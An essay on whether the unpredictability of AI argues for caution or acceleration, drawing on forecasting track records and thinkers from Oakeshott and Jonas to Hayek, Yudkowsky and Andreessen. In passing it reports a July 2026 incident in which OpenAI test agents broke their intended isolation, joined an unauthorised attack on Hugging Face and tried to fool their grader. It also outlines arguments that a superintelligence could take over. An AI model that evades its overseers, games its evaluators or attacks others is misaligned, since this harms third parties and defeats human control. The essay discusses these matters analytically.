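# Does an unpredictable technological future call for caution or for going ahead?

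## The question, its terms and the record of forecasts

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives and works, as electricity and the internet did. People have seldom predicted correctly what such a technology would do, and this difficulty has become a standard argument in disputes over whether to hold a new one back. The main current dispute is over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetic engineering were much the same.

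Both sides of the debate argue from the unpredictability of AI. Some people hold that because nobody can foresee what AI will do, its developers should stop, or at least slow down until somebody knows more. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen, accept the same premise but conclude that developers should go ahead. Cowen's examples are fire and the printing press. A single true premise cannot prove both conclusions, so at least one side must be relying on a further assumption, perhaps about how likely the harms are or which course is the safe default.

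### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, in his narrow sense, people know the possible outcomes and can work out the probability of each, by calculation or from data. One of his examples was the champagne trade, where some bottles always burst. The producer can't predict which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, people can't work out the probabilities because the situation is too unlike any earlier one. Later writers speak of deep uncertainty where nobody can give a defensible probability, or where nobody can even list the possible outcomes. Cowen's "radical uncertainty" means about the same.

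When probabilities are available, the usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new technology will bring either a gain of 10 or a loss of 50, and doing without it is worth 0. If the probability of the loss is 10%, the expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so going ahead looks right. If the probability is 20%, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so going ahead looks wrong. The break-even probability is one in six, or about 17%.

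So not knowing the probability matters only when knowing it could change the decision. On these numbers, someone who knows only that it lies between 1% and 10% should still go ahead. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the method can't settle the question, because that range includes values on both sides of the break-even point.

The answer also depends on whether people propose to stop a technology's development, release or wide adoption. Developing a technology means building and testing it, usually inside a company or laboratory. Releasing it means letting outsiders use it. Wide adoption comes when firms, schools and governments reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Anyone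 who agrees can favour strict limits on deployment and few on development.

This isn't obviously right. A virus can escape from a laboratory by accident. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, also puts much of the danger early, when a company's AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

### Five things that may be unpredictable

"Nobody can foresee what AI will do" can mean at least five things. It may be impossible to foresee:

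1. what the technology will be able to do;
2. when it will be able to do it;
3. its social effects, meaning how people and institutions will use it and how that will change them;
4. the worst case, both how bad it is and how likely;
5. the balance, meaning whether the whole thing turns out good or bad.

We can be ignorant about one of these without being ignorant about another. If someone released smallpox tomorrow, nobody could predict which cities it would reach or when, but nobody would doubt that the release was bad on balance. Nobody can list the theorems that a new mathematics institute will prove, yet few people would call founding one a gamble. Someone who concludes from "we can't foresee the social effects" that "we can't say whether it will be good or bad" needs a separate argument, and so does someone who concludes that we can't foresee the worst case.

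Forecasters have now attached dates to enough predictions about AI that others can check whether people can foresee its development, instead of only asserting or denying it.

### What AI systems would be able to do

In August 2021, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years of AI. It was his best guess at one plausible path, and he did not expect every detail to come true. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that call on one another and check one another's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", though the usual word now is agents. The developments came in the order he predicted and close to the years he gave.

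An outside reader graded the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 claims, 19 were fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share of fully right claims fell for later years, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so these figures are rough. His impression was that the technical claims had held up better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what the systems would be able to do. Some events also came sooner than the essay predicted. *Introducing AI 2027*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and that an AI system beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025.

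Still, Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and people talk about his essay because it did well, while nobody grades the many other essays from 2021 that did badly. An AI Digest survey, which asked 421 people for forecasts about the end of 2025, is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
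|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
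| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the five technical tests, with one clear miss on Cybench and smaller errors in both directions on the others. The table slightly overstates their accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% by the time the organisers updated the survey's reference numbers. The median forecast implied a gain of about 16 points from that score, and the actual gain was about 9.

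These people leaned towards fast progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Broader groups of experts have done worse, and their forecasts were too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed, so the progress the panel had expected to take five years had apparently already happened.

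A reader commenting below that report pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them and 14% means about two. The forecast and the result therefore differ by only about three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The institute's earlier work is better evidence that forecasts tend to be too low, because both domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting contests) had set theirs too low on three other benchmarks.

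The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasts varied. The top quarter of superforecasters gave at least 60% for the same programming test by 2030. Across the panel's questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. It is therefore too crude to say that the experts were wrong, since some of them presumably weren't.

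More recent scoring also finds that forecasts underestimated progress, though unevenly. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) covers forecasts made in January 2026 for two tasks in each of five fields, one that AI was given an 80% chance of managing within the year and a harder one given 20%. By mid-August the milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with several AI systems achieving perfect scores on the problems of that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Logistics was roughly on track. It remained unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for twenty, and a wedding for a hundred was far off. The piece concedes that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI systems, so a list of them tends to make progress look faster than it is.

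### When it would happen

*AI 2027* makes enough dated numerical predictions for its writers to measure how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning that it is keeping up. In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, so a change that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen in reality. Progress varied a lot between predictions. The best SWE-Bench score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Averaging the predictions individually, instead of grouping them by category, gives an overall pace of 75% or 84%.

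In August 2026 the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to a range of 70% to 90%, with 75% as the working figure. The increase reflects both events catching up with the forecasts and a change in the calculation. The group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where SWE-Bench had lagged. The group is also grading its own work, though it has been fairly open about its misses.

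How well the 75% figure reflects on their foresight depends on what they expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, expected slower progress. His median date for an AI that surpasses human programmers was 2030, whereas the scenario has it in March 2027, so he already expected part of the shortfall.

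Longer-range forecasts have shifted far more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, describes two large surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These milestones sound similar, yet their 2023 medians are 69 years apart, which suggests that respondents had no settled view of the future. According to the report, wording alone can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years.

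Forecasts also don't always move in one direction. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the expected arrival of general AI had moved much closer over the years, but the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them slightly in 2026. Some forecasts have also been too early. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been too bullish about when general AI would arrive. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

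Timing is hard to predict in a fairly ordinary way, since people can give ranges but the ranges are wide. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin (2026) interviewed, puts his median for transformative AI at 2038 and says he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. He uses the term for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of science. He wants governments to prepare for both the early and the late dates rather than plan around whichever is most convenient.

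### What it would do to society

Forecasts of social effects have been the least accurate. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted that AI-made propaganda would spread through 2024 and censorship would grow with it, until by 2026 American liberals and conservatives used separate sets of technology. That did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones "not directionally correct", and they report that he conceded the point.

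His own later account is more mixed and seems fairer. He was right that chatbot use would grow, but he underestimated how much. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his count the number is already in the billions. He was too optimistic about chip factories. He now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but with what he calls huge error bars, because the people who run bot farms and the platforms that host them do not publish what they know. Some social effects are hard to measure even after they have happened, so nobody can properly grade predictions about them.

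Other forecasters also erred in both directions. The AI Digest's forecasters, who were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone, expected about half the revenue that the AI companies reached. They also expected three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. *AI 2027* made its biggest predictive error on public attention to AI, by its team's own account, though the team wonders whether it picked a poor measure. The scenario also had the Chinese state consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the team sees no sign that it has. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, hardly anyone predicted the spread of AI companions or the cases of "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot feeds a user's delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not materialised.

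Epoch AI suggest that the difference arose because forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from, which more measurement might partly fix. Narayanan and Kapoor give the deeper reason that social effects come from the interaction between a technology and its users, so even perfect knowledge of the technology would not be enough to predict them. Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast, for example, depended on how companies would behave politically, which he could not have predicted from any insight into language models. He assumed that technology companies would keep openly taking sides in politics and that their opponents would build rival platforms, but the companies largely stopped, and some changed sides.

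### The worst case and the balance

The record of forecasts about catastrophe is almost empty, and for human extinction it must stay that way because nobody would be left to score them. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of steps towards catastrophe. Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. One event doesn't refute a forecast of 30%, but many respondents had explained that they didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and they seem to have been wrong about that. Epoch AI also mention a separate study in which superforecasters and biologists had badly underestimated the same kind of help.

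That is a reason to distrust reassurance about this particular danger, but it is not much of a guide to the larger one. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Neither their good results on programming and mathematics tests nor the failure of the propaganda forecast shows whether they are right.

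The large surveys of AI researchers also asked how likely the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task was to be good, neutral or bad. Nobody can score those answers yet, and a benchmark or a revenue figure couldn't settle the balance of good and bad, because it depends on how much weight people give to the gains and losses and on who bears them. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that two people who accept identical forecasts, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may still choose differently because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation in different ways.

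## How beliefs about foresight lead to caution or to permission

One might expect people's reading of the forecasting record to decide what they recommend, so that those who think the future unforeseeable hold back and those who think they can see it press on. In fact writers have defended all four combinations of belief and recommendation:

- The future is unforeseeable, so hold back (the philosophers Michael Oakeshott and Hans Jonas).
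- The future is unforeseeable, so let change run (the economist Friedrich Hayek and the journalist Virginia Postrel).
- The outcome is foreseeable, so stop (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI).
- The outcome is foreseeable, so hurry (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen).

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise that takes each of them from the belief to the recommendation.

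### Attachment to what exists

In his 1956 lecture "On Being Conservative", Oakeshott described conservatism as a disposition to prefer the familiar to the unknown and the tried to the untried, as Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* points out. Malcolm Pollack's *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d* reprints passages in which Oakeshott argues that changing one thing also changes the situation around it, so the total change is always bigger than the planned one and nobody can foresee all of it. He says there will be losses as well as gains, and that they will fall unequally on different people. Because innovation "entails certain loss and possible gain", Oakeshott puts the burden of proof on the innovator, who must show that the change will probably do good on the whole.

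Oakeshott's case for caution doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. A certain loss may be small, and giving up 1 for an even chance of gaining 10 is a good bet. His argument also requires that the present be good and that people be attached to it. He more or less says so in the excerpts Gauthier gives in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, where the conservative disposition is strongest in people who have much to enjoy and might lose it, and weak or absent where the present is "arid".

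So Pollack's advice suits some people better than others. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later, and a patient in that position has little reason to prefer the familiar world. A reader of Pollack's post objected that conservatives had been on the wrong side over slavery, votes for women and civil rights. Pollack answered that he wasn't defending people who resist a change even after careful thought has shown it to be just. His answer is fair, but it requires somebody to judge the change on its merits, so attachment to the present is no longer enough to decide whether to accept it.

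Attachment to existing arrangements is more than a bias, though, because people build careers and friendships around them. A replacement that is better on average may be no use to a fifty-year-old translator who has lost her trade. Oakeshott still allows for change, but he prefers it to be small, slow and aimed at a specific defect, with pauses to watch the results and adjust. By those tests, software that reads X-rays in a hospital short of radiologists does much better than a plan to build a general intelligence and let it improve everything.

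### Giving the bad forecast more weight

Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) about technologies whose effects reach across the planet and far into the future. He thought that people's power to act had outgrown their power to predict, and that this gap was itself a moral problem. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* summarises his view that we can hardly calculate the results of using such technologies by analogy with the past. Jonas concluded that we should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss.

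Jonas argued that when we act without knowing the outcome, we can fail in countless ways and succeed in only one. People can tolerate many failures in small matters, fewer in large ones, and none where the survival of humanity is at stake. He also thought that although we are free to decide whether to take the first step with a technology, later steps build on it and mistakes get harder to correct. And he held that a statesman may risk the whole nation to save it from destruction, but nobody has the right to risk "the existence or essence of man as a whole" in order to make life better.

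Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining in detail what we might lose to find out what we value. Scholars often connect this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection before anyone has full proof of harm. Bertrand (2019) examines the connection in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*.

The argument about odds depends on destruction being easier than creation. This is plausible as a general claim about complicated things. One match can burn a library that took centuries to collect, and most random changes to a working machine make it worse. But engineers try many designs and discard most of them rather than making changes at random, so the share of possible designs that fail is little evidence about the design they release. Jonas would have to show that a given technology really is a random guess.

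The premise is stronger when applied to what people do with a technology. If AI gives everyone more power to build and to destroy, a few destroyers may undo the work of many builders. The outcome depends on how well defenders use the same tools, which varies by field. For example, patching a computer system takes less time than vaccinating a population.

Jonas's rule is also hard to apply when each side prophesies doom. One person can say that AI will kill everyone, and another that a pandemic will unless AI helps to stop it. If both outcomes are merely possible, the rule requires us to heed both prophecies but gives no way to choose between them. Jonas's ban on risking humanity for the sake of an improvement is less vulnerable to this objection than his rule about forecasts, because it concerns what people may risk and for what reason. But the ban applies only if the risk to humanity is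 real, and a proponent of AI may deny that it is.

### What Popper's argument proves

Oakeshott and Jonas took it as an observation that people can't foresee the results of large changes. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove something close to it. His target was historicism, by which he meant the view that social science should discover laws of history and use them to predict what comes next. The argument appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out its five steps:

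1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would support such predictions.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Popper supports step 2 by arguing that if we could say today what we will know tomorrow, we would already know it. For example, if someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He worked out a stricter argument, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

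Step 2 has a gap, because people can predict *that* somebody will discover something without knowing what the discovery consists of. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves without knowing how developers would train them to do it well. The AI Digest forecasters predicted the best score on FrontierMath to within a point without being able to solve its problems. Popper's reasoning rules out knowing the content of a future discovery in advance, but much useful forecasting requires only the discovery's rough date or its effects.

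The move from step 2 to step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because knowledge may strongly influence history as a whole while some particular outcome stays the same whichever discoveries people make. Popper accepted this, writing that his argument refutes only the prediction of developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Mises Wire reports a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. In *Historical Laws*, his 1959 review of the book, Herbert Marcuse complains that Popper was selective in constructing the doctrine he attacked.

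For anyone deciding about a new technology, the main limit of the argument is that it has no premise about what is good or bad. A follower of Jonas can accept all five steps and conclude that we could be close to a disaster we can't foresee, while an accelerationist can accept them and conclude that no committee could know enough to plan the technology's future. Popper himself favoured what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers make small changes and look for their own mistakes. To reach that position, he also had to assume that the mistakes would be small enough to correct.

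### Trust in adjustment

Hayek was as doubtful about foresight as Oakeshott. *Michael Oakeshott*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, interprets Oakeshott's conservatism as a form of scepticism. In *Why I am Not a Conservative* (1960), Hayek calls the liberal, by which he means a defender of individual liberty and free markets, "fundamentally a skeptic". Yet Hayek wants people to let change run its course even when nobody can tell where it will lead.

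Hayek also trusts "the spontaneous forces of adjustment". He expects people to adapt to change without anyone directing them, especially in the economy, though he admits he can't tell how they will do it in a given case. In a 1945 essay, he used tin as an example. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, so buyers use less and sellers look for more, and hardly any of them need to know what happened. Hayek thinks conservatives distrust markets because they can't picture this kind of correction before it occurs, so they want an authority to keep change orderly.

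Postrel developed the same idea in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She divided people into "dynamists", who accept an open-ended future, and "stasists", who want either to keep things as they are or to have experts steer. She counted both the left-wing critic of biotechnology Jeremy Rifkin and the right-wing nationalist Pat Buchanan as stasists. Since nobody can know in advance which experiments will succeed, Postrel wanted general rules under which many people can try things, compete, criticise one another and copy what works. Tyler Cowen's 2023 case for going ahead with AI is similar in spirit, as is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's preference for resilience over attempts to foresee every danger.

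The record of market economies gives this trust a lot of support, but it also suggests when adjustment works. The tin buyer learns of the shortage quickly, loses his own money if he makes a mistake, and is still in business afterwards. If a factory poisons a river, the harm falls on people downstream, and prices give the owner no reason to stop. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, many people may have copied the mistake by then, and no adjustment is possible after a mistake that kills everyone.

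La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone with Hayek's confidence can point out that people noticed, published what had happened and began to argue about remedies, which is how trial and error should work. Someone without that confidence can reply that the next error of this kind may be much bigger. We can't tell from this event alone how large later errors will be.

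Hayek is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He says he would have little objection to conservatives if they merely disliked too rapid a change in institutions and public policy, because the case for going slowly there is strong. Sunstein, in *On Being A Conservative*, takes this passage as a sign that Hayek, too, tended to prefer small steps to large-scale change. Hayek objects to people who use the state to stop change or to hold it to a speed that suits the timid.

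It isn't clear how Hayek would have classified a frontier AI company. Its products compete in a market, and thousands of firms decide separately whether to use them. But a handful of people decide what to train, and several of them expect the result to transform every institution. Hayek also wrote, about governments, that "nobody is qualified to wield unlimited power". Anyone who believes AI could give a single company that sort of power has the same reason to worry about the company.

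### Knowing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive, who will build it or how it would defeat us. By superintelligence they mean an AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. They claim to know only that everyone will die if somebody builds one with anything like present methods. They compare this to dropping an ice cube into a glass of hot water, where nobody can predict the path of each molecule but everyone can predict that the ice will melt.

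Their theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses or can reliably read off what the system comes to pursue.
2. Many different inner drives would produce good behaviour in training, and they come apart in new conditions. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
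3. A superintelligence would therefore probably want strange things, and very few of those things would be easiest to get with humans alive and using resources.
4. It would win any conflict, just as a chess program beats a person who can't say which moves it will make.
5. Developers would have to get it right the first time, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

Popper's argument doesn't refute this, because Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen *if* somebody builds the thing, and he allowed conditional predictions of that kind. They also mean their claim to hold whatever people discover in the meantime, unless a discovery solves the problem in step 2. They think such a discovery is far off, so they want governments to halt the work worldwide.

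The comparison with ice shows that a claim of this form can be true, but it gives no reason to think this one is. We are sure about the ice because physicists have tested the theory behind it and everybody has watched ice melt, whereas no one has observed a superintelligence. The events of July fit the first two steps quite well, since the agents looked for ways to fool the system that was grading them. But those agents were not superintelligent, and their behavior is much less relevant to steps 3 to 5.

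Critics mostly attack the move from step 2 to step 3. Amodei has argued that the case for doom contains a hidden assumption that an AI will be fixed on a single narrow goal. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that this is "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. Even if the commenter is right, people have often been wrong after arguing carefully about things they had never seen.

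A reader can share some of the authors' worry without sharing their confidence. The break-even chance was one in six for a loss of 50, and it must be far lower if the loss is extinction. Someone who gives the theory a 10% chance might therefore still want to stop. But that person is betting under uncertainty rather than claiming that the outcome is foreseeable, and will have to defend the 10%.

### Knowing that it will be good

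In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Andreessen is just as confident about the end point. He expects every child to have an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist to have an AI assistant, and productivity, wages and employment to rise. He calls developing AI a moral obligation and wants companies to build it as fast as they can.

Andreessen's confidence about jobs also comes from a theory. The lump-of-labour fallacy, as economists call it, is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. Andreessen argues that machines make goods cheaper, that people spend the savings on other things, and that the new demand creates new jobs. This has happened many times, but in every case people could still do things that machines couldn't. The earlier cases therefore aren't evidence of what would happen with machines that can do the new jobs as well.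 His other forecasts are mostly about social effects, the kind that forecasters have so far got wrong most often.

He says the fear of extinction rests on a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and since it isn't alive it doesn't want anything. He also asks what observation could ever prove the pessimists wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares have only a partial answer to this good question, since they think nobody would survive the decisive test of their theory. But his own argument is weaker than it was in 2023. The agents in July carried out an attack that nobody had authorised, so whether or not they wanted anything, a system that isn't alive can follow a plan its owners didn't choose.

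Andreessen also says that the greatest risk is that China, rather than the West, comes to dominate AI. This reason to hurry requires hardly any forecast of what AI will do, because it depends only on AI being powerful and China continuing to develop it.

### The dispute over pace in September 2026

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four positions. He makes confident forecasts of both benefits and harms. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) also quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like July's could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asks the industry to improve its models more slowly, without stopping, because the work of preventing harm needs time to keep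 up. This is a narrower claim than the one The Korea Times' *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead* (2026) attributes to him, that the risks exceed the benefits.

His second premise is about what a delay could achieve. According to La Tercera, he saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because that year's models were too limited for anyone to seriously study deception or loss of control in them. In 2026 researchers can study these problems, and he thinks an extra year or two would be especially valuable. So he changed his recommendation partly because he now expects a delay to achieve more.

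President Trump replied within hours. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", so, like Andreessen, he claimed to know that the danger isn't real. He also argued from rivalry, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two days later he said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Here he conceded that something may need guarding against, but he trusted one person to deal with it, which Oakeshott and Hayek would both have disliked. In China, the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither government based its refusal on a belief that the future is unknowable.

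Some people who want fast AI progress still favour pacing it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that slowing down now would speed up progress overall, which he sums up in the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If so, the outcome isn't settled yet, and asking whether anyone can foresee it is partly the wrong question. In the earlier numerical example, slowing down enough to cut the chance of the loss from 20% to 10% would turn a bad bet into a good one, as long as any loss from the delay was smaller than the resulting expected gain of 4.

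This also depends on the premise that careful work lowers the risk by that much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and say that no amount of care is enough with present methods. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's proposals for legislation include outside testing and a speed limit meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Those measures would give companies more time and let outsiders see more of what they do, but they would make AI safer only if the companies can learn to control their systems in the time gained.

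## Testing the step from "nobody can know" to a decision

Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead with AI relies on our ignorance of the future more openly than almost any other, so it is a good test of whether ignorance alone can support a decision. He made it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Within days, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused him of a fallacy, and Cowen accused Alexander of misrepresenting him.

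### Cowen's argument

Cowen observes that most Americans alive today have lived in physical safety and without any radical change in technology. He thinks AI will end the technological calm and that hardly anyone is ready for it. From there he argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and the same was true of fire.
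2. It was still good, on balance, that people went ahead with them.
3. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone.
4. People who argue about such scenarios at length talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". Destruction is easier than creation, so it is also easier to describe, and the longer they argue the gloomier they get.
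5. The calm is ending whatever we do, so standing still isn't an option.
6. AI will bring large benefits, may help against other threats to human survival, and is better developed first in America than in China.
7. So "we should take the plunge".

He doesn't claim the plunge will be painless. He says the printing press also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he connects it with the Wars of Religion. He also supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

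Steps 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. In step 1 Cowen claims that people failed to foresee what happened, and in step 2 that what happened was good. If the good results of fire and printing are a reason to expect good results from AI, then we can foresee something about AI, namely the balance of good and bad. Cowen is agnostic about the details but fairly confident that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. That position is coherent, but his confidence comes from the historical record, not from anyone's ignorance. Justin Weinberg, the philosopher who edits the news site Daily Nous, similarly points out in the site's *Thinking about Life with AI* that calling AI as unpredictable as fire is itself a bold prediction.

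Step 4 is probably partly right. Kokotajlo's long, detailed forecast of AI propaganda, for example, seems to have been too gloomy. But a bias of this kind is only a reason to lower an estimate, and Cowen doesn't say by how much. Someone who rejects the long arguments returns to their earlier estimate, which needn't be close to zero. Cowen also explains the bias by saying that destruction really is easier than creation, which was one of Hans Jonas's reasons for caution. If he is right, people who think of more ways for things to go wrong than to go right may be describing the world correctly.

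Cowen raises the obvious objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers with step 5, that we are leaving the ground anyway. This is a claim about the alternatives to AI, and Cowen needs it because his agnosticism alone gives no reason to go ahead with AI. Whether the claim is true is a question for the discussion of what we lose by waiting.

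### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the mistake as reasoning from "the situation is completely uncertain" to "it'll be fine". He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he also thought things would probably turn out all right, but he objected to drawing that conclusion from complete uncertainty.

His main example is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers see approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he offered three guesses:

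- Very few things could kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't unless somebody gives a strong argument that it will. Alexander answers that no such record exists for alien starships or for machines cleverer than people, and that the result depends on which past cases we choose to count.
- There are perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1%. Alexander answers by listing things the aliens might be, such as scientists, missionaries or long dead. With a little more imagination he could get the chance that they kill us below 0.5%, which is absurd, because the items on such a list aren't equally likely or equally specific.
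- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no study of whether the virus passed between people and told the public that there was no evidence it did. They had no evidence that it didn't, either.

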